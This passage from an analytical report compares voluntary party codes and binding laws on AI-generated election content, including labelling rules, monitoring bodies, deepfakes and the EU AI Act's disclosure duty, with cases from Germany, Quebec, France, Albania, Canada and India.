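Quebec's text is the most permissive, or tied for most permissive, in every column. Its permissiveness is hardest to defend in the last column, which the other texts cover in simple ways. In Germany, for example, the parties promised not to campaign with deliberately false information even if it came from outside the party. The Vienna agreement also covers supporters, and it imposes a duty that the Quebec code does not. It acknowledges that no party can fully control what members and sympathisers post, but once signatories know about offending posts, they must use whatever legal means and party rules they have to get them removed or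 toned down.

Stricter wording did not make parties behave better, though. The German labelling rule was about as clear as such a rule can be, and the signatories ignored it. Precise wording lets outsiders show that a party has broken its promise, but somebody still has to check, and voters have to hear about it before they vote.

### Who watches, and when voters find out

Leaving complaints to the parties themselves works poorly when they all break a rule a little, because none of them has much reason to raise it. In Germany, a party manager who complained about the CSU's missing labels would have invited questions about unlabelled images from his own party or its youth organisation. Vienna's agreement set up a panel with one representative from each signatory, but only signatories could report a breach, so it had the same problem.

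In Cologne, several parties signed a local agreement, unrelated to AI, on how to campaign about migration, with Protestant and Catholic ombudspeople to monitor it. Particle's *Cologne Fairness Pact Draws Fire as AfD Rejects Rules* reports that the ombudspeople reviewed a CDU leaflet about a refugee shelter during the campaign. They found it misleading but not demeaning, and asked for clearer wording. Serap Güler, a CDU politician, refused to retract anything. The case shows that a named monitor can give voters an outside opinion before they vote, even when it cannot make a party change its position.

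By contrast, most findings about AI images came too late to influence the elections they covered. DFRLab published two days after the European vote, and the German study came out months after the election. A party that expects to be exposed only after the vote has little reason to worry about its reputation during the campaign. Researchers published updates during Quebec's campaign, so a weekly count of unlabelled party images would have been feasible, though it could not have proved a breach.

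All of Albania's major parties signed a code on digital campaigning at the Central Election Commission on 25 March 2025, ahead of that year's general election. According to International IDEA's *Albania breaks new ground with first digital campaigning code*, parties appointed contact people for digital matters, and civic groups and observers could monitor the campaign. As designed, the arrangement was better than Quebec's because it involved an electoral authority and every major party. It is unclear how well the parties kept their word.

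### Campaigns without a code

French parties had no shared code on AI in the municipal elections of March 2026, so their conduct can be compared with that of parties that made a pledge. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European group that investigates technology companies, covers what the parties posted on five platforms in the two months before the vote. Most of their AI content had no label, even when the file contained a watermark such as Google's SynthID. Parties were also increasingly replacing human-made campaign material with AI content. Use was heaviest on the right and far right, but the group also found one case from the Communist Party.

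*Artificial Elections 2.0* follows up AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024), which found 51 instances of AI images in that year's European and French legislative campaigns, none of them labelled. In 2026 "the majority" lacked labels, so at least some had them. Labelling in France therefore seems to have improved slightly without a party code, while German signatories labelled nothing under theirs. This is some evidence against a pledge making a large difference. But the French count is a year more recent than the German one and covers more platforms, and the platforms have their own duties under European law.

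The French campaign also had worse problems than missing labels. The research brief *L'IA dans les élections municipales 2026* describes defamatory deepfakes, misleading images and astroturfing, in which a campaign disguises its own messages as spontaneous public support. It also lists ordinary uses of AI, such as designing posters and answering questions about a candidate's platform, and warns against exaggerating the effect on voters.

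Canada entered its 2025 federal election campaign with no specific rules on AI, according to Ground News' *Parties head into election campaign with no rules and little transparency*. AI-generated fake news and deepfakes were widespread, including imitations of the broadcasters CBC and CTV, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy judged that they had little immediate effect on the election.

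A few cases like these cannot isolate the effect of a code. In Germany, the AfD published 39 AI images and the six signatories together published 11, but the AfD might have used more AI than its rivals even without the agreement. The BSW also refused to sign, and it published fewer AI images than the CSU, which did sign. To separate the effect of a pledge from the character of the parties that make it, researchers would need to count each party's images before and after the signing and compare the change with that of similar parties that did not sign. Identity and Democracy is the closest case here to a before-and-after comparison, but it is only one signatory and it signed reluctantly.

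The evidence is also mostly about labels, because they are easy to check. It is little help in judging whether a public promise deters a party from faking a rival's speech. A fake speech would cause a much bigger scandal than a missing label, so parties may well keep that promise more reliably.

### Binding rules

India's Election Commission issued an advisory telling parties to label any material that AI had generated or significantly altered, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *EC Issues Advisory on AI Usage in Election Campaigning*. An advisory is weaker than a statute, but this one comes from the body that runs the elections and applies even to parties that would not have signed a voluntary code.

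The European Union has gone further: since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. *KI*, a legal presentation by Fechner, Cornels and Beutner (2026), outlined this requirement in advance. The Act also requires a notice on AI-written texts about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed them and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption resembles the human-approval exception in the Quebec code, which also covers images, video and sound.

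A law does not guarantee labels either. Stricter European rules on identifying political advertising have applied since late 2025, and the AfD sees them as a way to eliminate political competitors, according to Das Parlament, the German parliament's newspaper. The rules were already in force when French parties posted their mostly unlabelled AI content in early 2026. However, a notice about who paid for an advertisement does not tell voters whether AI made it, and many of the French posts were probably not paid advertising.

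The duty to disclose deepfakes is still too new to judge, but three German state elections could provide a good test. Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin were due to vote in September 2026, just after the duty took effect. Researchers could repeat the 2025 Instagram count there to see whether parties that had ignored a voluntary label behaved differently under a legal duty, at least for images that count as deepfakes. Unlike the voluntary label, the legal duty would also apply to the AfD.
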